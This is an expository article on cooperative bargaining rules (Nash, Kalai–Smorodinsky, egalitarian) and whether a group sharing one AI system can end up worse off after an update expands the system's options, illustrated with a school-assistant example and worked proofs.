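# Can a group end up worse off when AI systems become able to do more? Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian bargaining over a growing set of options

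## What does it mean for a group to lose when an AI system can do more?

Cooperative bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies parties who can all gain from an agreement but disagree about which one to make. John Nash founded it in a 1950 paper. Its main object is the bargaining rule, a fixed procedure that selects one of the available options based on how much each party would benefit from each. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that works on making AI systems act on human wishes, have borrowed the theory because people with conflicting wishes often have to share one system. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes work that combines the benefits of different groups in a single welfare or bargaining objective.

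A school district provides one AI assistant for all its pupils. One group of parents wants it to answer homework questions directly, and another wants it to guide pupils to the answers with hints. The pupils sit in the same classes, so the district needs a single setting, which it chooses with a bargaining rule. An update later enables the assistant to mark essays and hold spoken conversations, and it can still do everything it could do before. The district applies the same rule to the longer list of options. Can one group of parents now end up worse off than before?

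Under Nash's rule, a group can lose when the list of options grows, even though the old compromise is still on it. A rule selects an option by comparing it with the others, and new options can change the comparison. Whether a group can lose depends on which rule the district uses and on how the list has grown.

### The bargaining problem

A group here is a set of people with shared preferences over how an AI system behaves, and the theory treats it as one bargainer. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, describes how a researcher turns a real dispute into a problem that a rule can solve. The researcher lists every available agreement, including those nobody would want. In the school case, these are all the ways the assistant could behave. The researcher then works out what happens if the parties fail to agree (perhaps the district buys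 no assistant) and assigns a number to each group's benefit from each agreement and from failing to agree.

The researcher then discards the agreements and keeps only the numbers. A behaviour that is worth 3 to the first group and 5 to the second becomes the point (3, 5). All the points together make up the feasible set, S. The point for a failure to agree is the disagreement point, d. The pair (S, d) is the whole bargaining problem.

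Two disputes with the same S and the same d count as the same problem and get the same answer, however much they differ in other ways. A promise the district once made to some parents can affect the outcome only if it is reflected in S or d. Kıbrıs notes that critics have objected to this, and that the objection applies to every rule discussed below.

The feasible set also contains lotteries. In Kıbrıs's example, a couple who cannot choose between the park and the movies on a Sunday can agree to toss a coin, and each person's benefit from the toss is the average of their benefits from the two outings. The school district could do the same by having the assistant give direct answers on a randomly chosen half of the assignments and hints on the other half. If direct answers give the two groups (1, 0) and hints give them (0, 1), this mixture gives (½, ½), and other odds give every other point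 on the straight line between (1, 0) and (0, 1). A set that contains the whole line between any two of its points is convex, so lotteries make S convex. This assumes that people value a lottery at its average benefit. All benefits in the model are therefore expected benefits, and a parent does not lose under the rule just because their child gets the unwanted setting on Monday.

Another assumption is free disposal, which means that anyone can lower one group's benefit without changing the others'. If (3, 5) is feasible, then so are (2, 5) and (3, 4), and so on down to the disagreement point. The literature calls feasible sets with this property comprehensive. Several guarantees depend on this assumption. Wasting something is usually easy, but it is far from obvious whether the assumption holds for a model that all groups share. The remaining assumptions are technical, except that at least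 one option must make every group better off than disagreement, since otherwise there is nothing to bargain over.

Any group can bring about the disagreement point by refusing to agree, so the rules below consider only options that give every group at least its disagreement benefit. From here on, a group's benefit means its gain over having no agreement, so every group's disagreement benefit is zero. Shifting the numbers this way does not change what any of the three rules chooses.

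Each group also has an aspiration (a₁ for the first group, a₂ for the second, and so on), which is the most it could get while no other group falls below its disagreement point. The aspirations together form the aspiration point, which normally lies outside S because the groups cannot all have their best outcome at once.

Two standards of efficiency come up repeatedly. An option is Pareto optimal if no other option makes one group better off without making another worse off. It is weakly Pareto optimal, an easier standard to meet, if no other option makes every group better off.

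### Three rules and one small problem

With disagreement at zero, and writing x₁, x₂, … for the groups' benefits, the rules are:

- **Nash rule:** choose the option in S with the largest product x₁ · x₂ · … · xₙ.
- **Kalai–Smorodinsky rule:** give every group the same fraction of its aspiration, x₁/a₁ = x₂/a₂ = … = xₙ/aₙ, and make that fraction as large as S allows.
- **Egalitarian rule:** give every group the same benefit, x₁ = x₂ = … = xₙ, and make that benefit as large as S allows.

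The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks the point where a straight line from the disagreement point to the aspiration point leaves S. The egalitarian rule picks the point where the line from the disagreement point along which all benefits are equal leaves S. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), a machine-learning paper that treats training a fair model as a bargaining problem, notes that Kalai–Smorodinsky equalises relative improvements while the egalitarian rule equalises absolute gains.

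Kıbrıs applies all three to a negotiation between the European Union and a country that wants to join it. They have to agree on the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the country will charge on imports from the Union. If the talks fail, both get 0. In one version, the Union's benefit is 1 − t and the country's is √t. Because of the square root, the first bit of tariff is worth far more to the country than the last, and a quarter of the maximum tariff gives it half of the maximum benefit. The square root also makes the country averse to risk. The possible agreements form an outward-bulging curve from (1, 0), where the tariff is zero, to (0, 1), where it is at its maximum. The feasible set is everything between this curve and the origin. Each side's aspiration is 1.

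The Nash rule maximises (1 − t)√t. Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − t)/(2√t) = √t, so 1 − t = 2t and t = 1/3. The Union gets 0.67 and the country 0.58. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, both sides must get the same fraction of their aspirations. Both aspirations are 1, so 1 − t = √t. With s = √t, the equation becomes s² + s − 1 = 0, which gives s = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.62 and t ≈ 0.38. Each side gets 0.62. The egalitarian rule leads to the same equation.

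The Nash rule favours the Union because lowering the tariff from 0.38, the equal outcome, to 1/3 raises the Union's benefit by about 8 per cent and reduces the country's by about 7 per cent, so the product rises slightly, from 0.382 to 0.385. The rule accepts any trade in which one side's percentage gain is large enough to raise the product despite the other side's percentage loss, whichever side is already ahead. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gets the same numbers from dividing a pie between a risk-neutral person and a risk-averse one. The pie and the tariff have the same S and d, so they are the same problem in this theory.

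The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules give the same result here only because the two aspirations are equal. They give different results in Kıbrıs's other versions of the negotiation. Each cell lists the Union's benefit first.

| Benefits (Union, country) | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − t, t | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| 1 − t, √t | (0.67, 0.58) | (0.62, 0.62) | (0.62, 0.62) |
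| 2(1 − t), t | (1.00, 0.50) | (1.00, 0.50) | (0.67, 0.67) |

The bottom row is the top row with the Union's benefit measured in different units, which doubles every number for the Union. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules still choose a tariff of one half because they are scale invariant, meaning that a change in one group's units does not change the chosen option. Kalai–Smorodinsky has this property because doubling a group's numbers also doubles its aspiration, though Garrido-Merchán wrongly lists the rule as not scale invariant. The egalitarian rule moves the tariff to two thirds because it compares the Union's numbers directly with the country's. To use it, the school district would first have to decide how much benefit to one group of parents equals a unit of benefit to the other.

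### Prediction or recommendation

Nash took his bargaining rule as a prediction of what rational bargainers will agree on, and one test of such a prediction is how well it describes real negotiations. A bargaining rule can also be read as a recommendation to an arbitrator, and then the test is whether the parties, or society, would want an arbitrator to reach the outcomes it recommends.

The predictive reading has some formal support. Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game in which two players take turns to propose a split of a pie, and each refusal multiplies the pie's value by a discount factor δ. The player who proposes first gets a share of 1/(1 + δ), which Garrido-Merchán calculates as two thirds when δ is 0.5, 0.526 when it is 0.9 and 0.5025 when it is 0.99. As the players become more patient and δ approaches 1, the outcome approaches Nash's equal split. Kıbrıs reports that Binmore, Rubinstein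 and Wolinsky proved the corresponding result for more general bargaining problems in 1986. However, this result is about one negotiating procedure, and a different procedure could lead to a different outcome.

Treating Nash's rule as a recommendation is more contested than treating the other two rules that way. Ken Binmore wrote in 1992 that authors who use Nash's axioms (the properties from which Nash derived the rule) as criteria of fair arbitration have misunderstood him, and that other rules do make sense for that purpose. *Fair Bargains*, a paper on distributive justice, accepts the point about the axioms but still argues for interpreting Nash's theory in terms of fairness.

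The recommending sense is usually the relevant one for a shared AI system, because a developer, a regulator or a school district picks the objective and applies it to everyone, and the groups may never negotiate. If a rule leaves a group with less after an update, the group has a complaint against whoever chose the rule. In the predictive sense, the same loss would only be a forecast of how negotiations will go.

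### Four promises, from broad to narrow

An expansion is a change after which every old combination of benefits is still available and some new ones are too. In symbols, the new feasible set T contains the old set S, and the disagreement point stays where it was. Economists have formulated several requirements on what a rule may do to the groups when this happens:

- **Resource monotonicity**, the general idea, is that nobody loses when there is more to share.
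- **Strong monotonicity** is that idea applied to bargaining problems: no group loses from any expansion of the feasible set.
- **Individual monotonicity** requires that a group does not lose from an expansion that leaves every other group's aspiration unchanged.
- **Restricted monotonicity** requires that no group loses from an expansion that leaves all aspirations unchanged.

Resource monotonicity comes from the study of how to divide things. *Axiomatic Characterizations of Draft Rules* (2022), a paper on the drafts in which sports teams pick new players, lists two 1988 papers, one by Chun and Thomson and one by Moulin and Thomson, among the earliest analyses of the property. It also gives a practical reason for wanting the property, which is that heirs who divide an estate under a rule that has it have no incentive to destroy part of the estate. The parallel for AI is a group that tries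 to block an update because it expects the update to leave it worse off.

In the bargaining setting, each requirement implies the next, but none implies the one before it. A rule that protects every group in every expansion also protects a group when the other groups' aspirations don't change. If no group's aspiration changes, that condition holds for every group, so individual monotonicity protects them all.

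Individual monotonicity is the easiest of these requirements to misread. Suppose the update to the school assistant raises the aspiration of the parents who favour hints and leaves that of the other parents unchanged. The requirement then protects the parents who favour hints, because nobody else's aspiration has changed. It does not protect the other parents, although they are the ones who might worry.

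### Worse off than before, or behind the others

All four requirements compare a group's benefit before and after the expansion. A group loses if its benefit falls, not if it gains less than its neighbours. *Resource-monotonicity and Population-monotonicity in Connected Cake-cutting* (2017) follows the same convention for dividing a cake, with axioms that concern absolute values only.

In the tariff problem, for example, the feasible set for the benefits 1 − t and t is a triangle. The set for 1 − t and √t contains this triangle, because √t is at least t when t is between 0 and 1. Kıbrıs presents the pair to show the effect of risk aversion, but the second set of benefits also expands the first, and both aspirations remain at 1. The Nash rule moves the outcome from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.67, 0.58), so the Union gains 0.17 and the country gains 0.08. Someone who cares about equality may object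 to the unequal gains, perhaps rightly, but the country is still better off.

A complaint that a group lost differs from a complaint that it gained less than another group, because only the second requires a common scale for the two groups' utilities. If a group's own utility falls, it falls in any units. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules don't use a common scale, so a definition of loss that required one would bring back the comparison they avoid.

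A group that loses is still no worse off than it would be with no agreement, because all three rules keep every group at or above its disagreement point both before and after the expansion. Parents whose benefit falls from 0.6 to 0.4 would still rather have the assistant than not, so they have no reason to leave the shared system, but they do have a reason to wish the update had never happened.

A single expansion in which everyone gains, like the one from the triangle to the larger set, does not show that a rule satisfies any of the four guarantees, because each guarantee covers every expansion of its kind. Under the Nash rule, someone can lose even when an expansion leaves every aspiration unchanged, so the rule fails restricted monotonicity, the narrowest of the four.

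## How can the Nash rule leave a group with less after an expansion?

Suppose the school assistant can behave in three ways. As before, direct answers give the two groups of parents (1, 0) and hints give them (0, 1). In the third, worked-example mode, the assistant solves a similar exercise and leaves the pupil to do the assigned one. Both groups rather like this mode, which gives them (0.75, 0.75). With lotteries and free disposal, the feasible set has corners at the origin, (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 0).

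The Nash rule picks the worked-example mode, which gives each group 0.75, because it has the largest product of the two groups' benefits. Along the edge from (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.75), group 2 gets y = 1 − x/3 when group 1 gets x, so the product is x − x²/3, which rises along the whole edge. The set is symmetric, so the product also rises along the other edge towards the same corner, where it is 0.5625.

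An update then adds one behaviour, in which the assistant gives the full answer and afterwards questions the pupil about it aloud. Group 1 gets everything it wants from this, and group 2 gets 0.7. The feasible set now has corners at the origin, (0, 1), (1, 0.7) and (1, 0). Its upper edge is the line y = 1 − 0.3x, along which the product xy = x − 0.3x² rises until x = 1, so the Nash rule picks the new behaviour, with a product of 0.7. The update reduces the payoff of group 2, the parents who wanted hints, from 0.75 to 0.7.

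They lose even though the update raised the most they could have at every level of benefit to the other group:

| Group 1's benefit | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 2's best possible benefit before | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Group 2's best possible benefit after | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

The district could have used the update without hurting anyone. Using the new behaviour on three quarters of the assignments and hints on the rest would give the groups (0.75, 0.775). Using it on five sixths would give them (0.83, 0.75), which leaves group 2 with the same as before the update. The products are only 0.58 and 0.63, so the Nash rule picks neither. Both aspirations are 1 before and after the update, so the Nash rule violates restricted monotonicity in this example.

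Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017), in *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem*, credit this objection to Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), who proposed a rival rule that avoids such losses in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*. Kapeller and Steinerberger draw another pair of sets, one inside the other, for which the Nash outcome moves from (0.7, 0.7) to (0.8, 0.65).

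### The rate of exchange between the groups

Write the upper edge of the feasible set as y = g(x), the most that group 2 can have when group 1 has x. The Nash rule maximises x · g(x). On a smooth edge, the derivative of this product is zero at the maximum, so g(x) + x · g′(x) = 0, which rearranges to

−g′(x) · x / g(x) = 1.

The left-hand side is the percentage that group 2 loses when group 1 gains 1 per cent. The rule moves along the edge in group 1's favour until that loss reaches 1 per cent. An abstract for the article *The Nash bargaining solution* gives an equivalent condition, that the ratio of the two benefits equals the ratio of the marginal benefits.

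The percentage one group loses when the other gains 1 per cent changes abruptly at a corner. The Nash rule stops there if that loss is below 1 per cent on one side of the corner and above 1 per cent on the other. De Clippel (2004), in *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, writes this condition as two inequalities on the slopes. The mode in the worked example was such a corner, because from (0.75, 0.75) a 1 per cent gain for either group would have meant a 3 per cent loss for the other.

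The update changed these terms. At (0.75, 0.775), on the new edge directly above the old compromise, a 1 per cent gain for group 1 reduces group 2's payoff by only about 0.3 per cent. Under the Nash rule, the solution therefore moves along the edge to (1, 0.7). Even there the reduction is only 0.43 per cent, and the movement ends because group 1 can gain no more.

Group 2's change therefore has two parts. With group 1 held at 0.75, the larger set would raise group 2 from 0.75 to 0.775, a gain of 0.025. The move along the new edge then takes group 2 from 0.775 to 0.7, a loss of 0.075. Economists similarly split the effect of a price change on a shopper into the effect of being richer or poorer and the effect of the new prices. Here the update made it possible for both groups to gain, but it also let group 1 gain a lot for each small loss to group 2, and this second effect on group 2 was three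 times as large as the first.

An update harms neither group if it leaves the rate of exchange unchanged. If a faster assistant makes every behaviour worth 20 per cent more to both groups, every product rises by 44 per cent, so the same behaviour still has the largest product and the groups move from (0.75, 0.75) to (0.9, 0.9). If only group 1 values everything 20 per cent more, group 2 stays at 0.75, because the rule is scale invariant. A loss requires an update that improves some behaviours much more than others. Many capability updates probably do this, since a new skill such as speech improves only the behaviours that use it.

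### How much a group can lose

The Nash rule does put a floor under the loss, and one inequality is enough to prove it. Take any feasible set with n groups, let x* be the Nash outcome, and let z be any other feasible option. A lottery that gives z with a tiny probability ε, and x* otherwise, is also feasible. It changes group i's benefit by the fraction ε(zᵢ/xᵢ* − 1). For tiny changes, the fractional change in a product is the sum of the fractional changes in its factors. That sum cannot be positive, because x* already has the largest product. Therefore

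z₁/x₁* + z₂/x₂* + … + zₙ/xₙ* ≤ n.

Let z be the option at which group i reaches its aspiration aᵢ. The other terms are at least zero, so aᵢ/xᵢ* ≤ n, which means each group gets at least 1/n of its aspiration.

De Clippel proves that the Nash rule has a stronger property, midpoint domination, when a group can always give up a little benefit to raise another's. Every group then does at least as well as it would on average if one group were drawn at random and chose whatever is best for itself. If groups can't always make such trades, the property can fail. De Clippel's example is a set with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), where the Nash rule picks (1, 1). The random draw gives group 1 an average of 1.5, because group 2's favourite option, (1, 1), also benefits group 1. The weaker guarantee still holds, since group 1 gets exactly half of its aspiration of 2.

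To bound how much a group can lose from an expansion, let z be the old Nash outcome, which is still available in the larger set. If xᵢ is a group's benefit before the expansion and xᵢ′ its benefit after, the inequality becomes x₁/x₁′ + … + xₙ/xₙ′ ≤ n. Every term is positive, so each must be less than n, which means that each group keeps more than 1/n of its original benefit.

With two groups, neither can lose half or more of its benefit, and a large loss for one requires an even larger proportional gain for the other. If group 2 keeps a fraction f of its benefit, then by the inequality group 1's benefit must grow by a factor of at least f/(2f − 1).

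| Group 2 loses | Group 1 must gain at least |
|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 33.3% | 100% |
| 45% | 450% |
| 50% or more | impossible |

These bounds cannot be tightened. Suppose the first feasible set is the unit square, so both groups can have 1, and the expansion adds the point (M, M/(2M − 1)) for some M above 1. The edge from (1, 1) to the new point has slope −1/(2M − 1). Along this edge, each small step gives group 1 a larger percentage gain than group 2's percentage loss, until the two become equal at the new point, so the Nash rule selects that point. Group 2 falls from 1 to 0.67 when M is 2, to 0.526 when M is 10 and to 0.503 when M is 100. An update that made the assistant a hundred times as valuable to one group could therefore nearly halve its value to the other.

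When many groups share a system, the Nash rule guarantees each of them only a small part of its earlier benefit. Suppose a hundred groups each have 1, the most any of them can get before an update, and the update adds an option that gives 1.1 to ninety-nine of them and 0.1 to the last. The ratios of old to new benefit add up to 99/1.1 + 1/0.1 = 100, which just satisfies the inequality. This is enough to make the new option the Nash outcome, because ratios that average at most 1 also have a product of at most 1. One group therefore loses 90 per cent of its benefit while each of the others gains 10 per cent.

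### Expansions that harm nobody

The simplest case in which neither group loses is transferable benefit, where the groups can pass benefit to each other at a fixed rate. The feasible set contains every pair with x + y at most c. The Nash rule gives each group c/2, so both gain whenever c grows. For example, an update might make the assistant cheaper to run, and the district might refund the savings to the parents. This is a case of transferable benefit if each group values the money at face value and nothing else is at stake.

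However, benefits don't have to be transferable at a fixed rate. *Monotonicity properties of bargaining solutions when applied to economics* (Chun and Thomson, 1988) studies what happens when two people divide a stock of goods and the stock grows. According to a review of the paper, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules are strongly monotonic when there is a single good, but both lose this property as soon as there are two.

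Suppose two groups divide a single good, such as H hours of processing time on a shared AI system, and each additional hour is worth less to a group than the one before. Under the Nash rule, neither group gets fewer hours when H grows. The rule divides the hours so that one more minute would raise both groups' benefits by the same percentage, and that percentage falls as a group gets more hours. If H grew and group 2 got fewer hours, its percentage would rise. Group 1's percentage would have to rise too, which means group 1 would also get fewer hours. But both groups cannot get fewer hours when there are more to divide.

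The argument fails when there is a second good. Suppose group 2's benefit is the fraction of the hours it receives. Group 1 wants lessons in a language that the assistant handles badly, so it can use at most a fifth of the hours. Its benefit is the fraction of the hours that it receives and can use. The Nash rule gives group 1 a fifth of the hours and group 2 the rest, for benefits of (0.2, 0.8). If an update makes the assistant fluent, group 1 can use any number of hours, and the rule splits them equally, for benefits of (0.5, 0.5). Group 2 loses more than a third of its benefit, although the number of hours hasn't changed and the old division is still possible.

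This may be the most realistic way for an AI improvement to hurt someone under the Nash rule. The update made a scarce resource valuable to group 1 without changing group 2's own use of the assistant. Group 1's aspiration rose from 0.2 to 1, so even individual monotonicity would not have protected group 2.

Having several goods does not cause losses under the Nash rule when the goods don't make each other more valuable. In *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting*, Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2015) study the division of a resource such as land, whose parts differ in value from person to person. They prove that nobody loses under the Nash rule when the resource grows, assuming that two plots together are worth the sum of what each is worth alone. They also show that older procedures can leave someone worse off. In their example, Alice cuts a strip of riverbank into two pieces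 that she values equally, and Bob takes the one he prefers, which is worth 7.53 to him. When new land appears at the eastern end, Alice's cut moves east, into the stretch that Bob likes most, and his better piece is then worth only 6.11.

Segal-Halevi and Sziklai also prove that the Nash division coincides with the outcome of a market in which everyone starts with the same amount of money, which helps explain why the two cases differ. When benefits are additive, new land draws some of the money away from the old land, so nobody has to pay more for what they already had. In the language example, fluency and hours are worth more together than apart, so fluency brings a new buyer into the market for hours and the price of hours goes up.

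The protection for additive benefits has limits. *Resource-monotonicity and Population-monotonicity in Connected Cake-cutting* proves that if a share counts only as one unbroken block, such as a continuous period of access to the system, no rule can be Pareto optimal, give each of n people at least 1/n of the total by their own valuation, and also guarantee that nobody loses when there is more to share.

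*Competitive division of a mixed manna* (2017) studies how to divide a mixture of things people like and things they dislike. With linear preferences, its market-based rule for dividing goods never makes anyone worse off when a good becomes more plentiful. But with two or more burdens, no efficient rule that selects a single outcome and gives everyone at least the value of an equal share can guarantee that no one loses when a burden shrinks. Suppose teachers divide the work of checking the assistant's essay marks and its answers to pupils. Under any such rule, an update that reduces one of these chores would sometimes leave a teacher worse off.

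### Almost transferable benefit

Gugl and Leroux (2009), in *Share the Gain, Share the Pain?*, look for the exact condition under which everyone gains or everyone loses together. They consider people who produce several goods jointly and then share them, such as a married couple. Benefit is almost transferable if the efficient combinations always satisfy

f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ) = Φ,

where each fᵢ is an increasing function that stays the same whatever the group can produce, and only the total Φ changes. The case of one good fits this pattern, with fᵢ converting a person's benefit back into the hours it takes to produce it.

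In one of their examples, the efficient edge is x^(3/2) + y² = Φ. Maximising the product xy gives x^(3/2) = 4Φ/7 and y² = 3Φ/7. These shares of Φ are fixed, so when Φ doubles from 1 to 2, the Nash outcome moves from (0.69, 0.65) to (1.09, 0.93) and both people gain. The argument about the hours, with Φ in place of H, shows that under the Nash rule both people gain whenever Φ grows, provided benefit is almost transferable.

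Gugl and Leroux also prove the converse, that if benefit is not almost transferable, some change in what the people can produce makes one of them gain and another lose. Their theorem covers the Nash rule and a wider family of rules that maximise a sum of functions of the individual gains.

The condition is demanding because it holds only if the best mix of goods to produce does not depend on who gets how much of them. For an AI system, the groups would have to agree on which system to build and disagree only about how to share its use. Parents who want answers and parents who want hints disagree about the system itself. Money can sometimes make the condition hold anyway. Gugl and Leroux include a case with one public good and one private good, in which each person's benefit is their private consumption plus the value they place on the public good. In the school example, the district could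 choose the setting with the highest total value and compensate the parents who like it less. This works only if there is enough money for the payments.

Gugl and Leroux accept that almost transferable benefit seems rare in practice and that some readers may see their theorem as an argument against the Nash rule. The research on families that they cite also suggests that the condition is rare. It finds that couples divide their work differently when one spouse's prospects outside the marriage change, even if what the couple can do together stays the same. Under almost transferable benefit, such a change would affect who gets what but not how they divide their work.

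The converse is weaker for expansions than it looks, because Gugl and Leroux prove it by constructing a change that removes some options as it adds others, so that the new efficient edge crosses the old one. In another of their examples, two people share a budget, and each uses part of it on a good that the other doesn't want. The efficient edge is the straight line x/a₁ + y/a₂ = 1, where a₁ and a₂ are the aspirations, and the Nash rule gives each person half of their aspiration. Benefit is not almost transferable here, because a₁ and a₂ can change separately. Yet if a₂ rises and a₁ stays the same, the second person gains and the first loses nothing. Similarly, under the Nash rule, an AI update that improves a feature only one group uses doesn't harm the other group, provided each group can turn any part of the shared budget into benefit at a constant rate.

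Lahiri (1992), in *Resource Monotonicity of Bargaining Solutions*, studies bilateral monopoly, a market with one seller and one buyer. A bargaining rule is resource monotonic if neither side loses when resources grow. Under additional assumptions, Lahiri establishes that the main bargaining rules meet this condition even when each side cares about what the other consumes. The nearest AI equivalent is a developer that builds a system for one large customer. The result shows that such concerns do not necessarily lead to a loss, but leaves open how often they do.

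### Reasons to accept the loss

A defender of the Nash rule can point out that if the district reversed the update and went back to the worked-example mode, group 2's benefit would rise by 7 per cent, from 0.7 to 0.75, but group 1's would fall by 25 per cent, from 1 to 0.75. The inequality behind the loss limit guarantees that a group's percentage gain from returning to the old outcome never exceeds the sum of the others' percentage losses. The rule also ignores added options that the groups would not choose, so no one can change the outcome by adding them.

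Rachmilevitch (2015), in *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian*, describes the Nash rule as a compromise between maximising the total benefit and maximising the smallest benefit, leaning towards the total. In another paper, Rachmilevitch imagines a bargainer arguing for a larger total by saying "it will only cost you a little but will help me a lot." In the school example, the total rises from 1.5 to 1.7.

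With two groups, if the smaller benefit falls after an expansion, the total always rises. Let m be the smaller benefit and s the total, so that the product is m(s − m). Because m is at most half of s, lowering m lowers the product, and lowering s as well lowers it further. So if m fell and s did not rise, the product would be lower than before. This is impossible, because the Nash rule picks the largest available product and the old outcome is still available. By the same reasoning, if the total falls, the smaller benefit rises.

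Whether the total or the smaller benefit rises can depend on the units. If we measure group 2's benefit in units a tenth of the size, the outcome moves from (0.75, 7.5) to (1, 7). The total then falls from 8.25 to 8, and the smaller benefit rises from 0.75 to 1. The rule still chooses the same behaviour, but the reason to give the parents who lost is different. Anyone who wants to tell them that the total went up must first defend a common scale for the two groups' benefits.

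With three groups the defence can fail altogether, because the Nash rule can do worse on both standard aims, the smallest benefit and the total. Suppose the groups can have up to (1, 1, 10) at once, which the rule picks, and an update adds (0.9, 3, 8). The ratios of old to new benefit add up to 1.11 + 0.33 + 1.25 = 2.69, which is below 3, so the rule moves to the new option. The product more than doubles because the second group's benefit triples, but the smallest benefit falls from 1 to 0.9 and the total from 12 to 11.9.

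Other rules can't easily do better than the Nash rule at protecting the total and the smallest benefit. Rachmilevitch (2015), in *Tempered Utilitarianism, Tempered Egalitarianism, and the Nash Bargaining Solution*, considers rules that satisfy midpoint domination and give every group its aspiration whenever all the aspirations are feasible together. No such rule can guarantee that the total never falls in an expansion, or that the smallest benefit never falls.

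These arguments are about the size of the gains and losses, but people may object to losing from growth whatever the size of the loss. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai point to the seats in the US House. Under earlier methods of allocating them, a state could lose a seat because the House grew, an anomaly known as the Alabama paradox. Legislators eventually adopted a method without such anomalies, even though it doesn't guarantee that each state's seats match its share of the population as closely as whole numbers allow. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai conclude that monotonicity matters to people about as much as proportionality does, though they call the evidence indirect.

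## When does the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule protect a group, and when does it not?

The update that cut group 2's benefit from 0.75 to 0.7 under the Nash rule would raise both groups' benefits from 0.75 to 0.769 if the school district used the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Both aspirations are 1 before and after the update, so the rule picks the best equal outcome each time. On the new edge, y = 1 − 0.3x, the benefits are equal at 1/1.3.

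Roth's *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* (1979) recounts that Howard Raiffa studied the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule in 1953 as a way for an impartial arbiter to settle a dispute. In 1975, Kalai and Smorodinsky proved that, for two bargainers, it is the only rule that meets four particular requirements.

### The theorem for two groups

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is the only rule for two groups that satisfies Pareto optimality, scale invariance, individual monotonicity and symmetry. Symmetry means that both groups get the same benefit whenever swapping them leaves the feasible set unchanged.

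The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is individually monotonic, meaning that a group cannot lose from an expansion that leaves every other group's aspiration unchanged. Suppose group 1 did end up with less after such an expansion. Its aspiration is at least as high as before, so it must receive a smaller fraction of that aspiration. The rule gives every group the same fraction, and the other groups' aspirations are unchanged, so they also end up with less. But the old outcome is still available and gives every group more. By free disposal, the rule could then have given all groups a larger common fraction, which is a contradiction because it always picks the largest one. This argument works for any number of groups.

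The proof that no other rule qualifies is short enough to give in full. Kıbrıs sets it out for two groups:

1. Because the rule is scale invariant, we can choose units in which both aspirations are 1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome in the feasible set S is then some equal pair (x, x).
2. Let T be the smaller set with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (x, x) and (0, 1). All four points belong to S, so T lies inside S.
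3. T is symmetric, and (x, x) is its only equal outcome that is Pareto optimal. Any rule that satisfies symmetry and Pareto optimality must therefore pick (x, x) in T.
4. S is an expansion of T with the same aspirations. Monotonicity means that both groups must get at least x in S.
5. No other option in S gives both groups at least x, so the rule must pick (x, x) in S as well.

Step 5 requires (x, x) to be Pareto optimal in S. If S contained some (x, y) with y > x, a lottery between (x, y) and (1, 0) would give an equal outcome better than (x, x), which contradicts the choice of x.

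Step 4 compares two sets with the same aspirations, so the whole proof needs only restricted monotonicity, the narrowest of the four guarantees. Roth pointed this out and added that it was already clear from Kalai and Smorodinsky's own treatment. A district that wants restricted monotonicity and the proof's other three properties must therefore use the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which also satisfies individual monotonicity but not strong monotonicity.

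The proof also shows that a claim in the chapter it comes from is wrong. Kıbrıs lists Yu's rules, which pick the option closest to the aspiration point, as individually monotonic. The proof uses scale invariance only to set both aspirations to 1, so when they already are 1, any symmetric, Pareto optimal rule with restricted monotonicity must pick the best equal outcome. Yu's rules often pick something else. If the feasible set has corners at (0, 0), (0, 1), (0.7, 0.7) and (1, 0), the option closest to (1, 1) in ordinary distance is (0.7, 0.7). Adding the option (0.6, 1) moves the closest point to about (0.66, 0.86), so group 1 loses even though both aspirations are still 1.

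### What the guarantee covers

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule protects a group from losing when the set of options grows, as long as no other group's aspiration rises. If nobody's aspiration rises, the groups share the gains in proportion to their aspirations.

The Nash rule can share the same growth very unevenly, even when nobody loses. In the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), both rules pick (0.5, 0.5). If the option (0.5, 1) is added, the Nash rule picks it, so group 2 gets the whole gain, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks (0.67, 0.67). In *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, Steinerberger (2026) proves that the distance between these two points, √5/6 or about 0.37, is the largest possible between the two rules when both aspirations are 1. Steinerberger says the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule ignores group 2's advantage here, while the Nash rule perhaps overemphasises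 it, and cites some experimental evidence from Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello that people prefer something closer to Kalai–Smorodinsky.

The guarantee is slightly broader than usually stated, because a group can lose only if some other group's aspiration has grown by a larger percentage than its own. Each group receives the same fraction of its own aspiration, so the group whose aspiration has grown by the largest percentage also does best in percentage terms. If that group lost, every group would lose, which cannot happen because the old outcome is still available. For example, if an update makes every behaviour worth 20 per cent more to everyone, nobody loses.

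New abilities often break the condition, because an update raises a group's aspiration whenever the group likes something new better than everything it had before. For example, parents who want their children to practise speaking French get a new favourite behaviour when the assistant learns to speak French well. The update in the school example was unusual because it made compromise easier without changing either group's aspiration.

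The earlier language-lesson example shows what happens then. Before the assistant becomes fluent, the groups' aspirations are 0.2 and 1, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives them (0.17, 0.83). Afterwards both aspirations are 1 and the rule gives (0.5, 0.5). Group 2 loses 40 per cent of its benefit, slightly more than the 37.5 per cent it loses under the Nash rule.

### An ability that serves only one group

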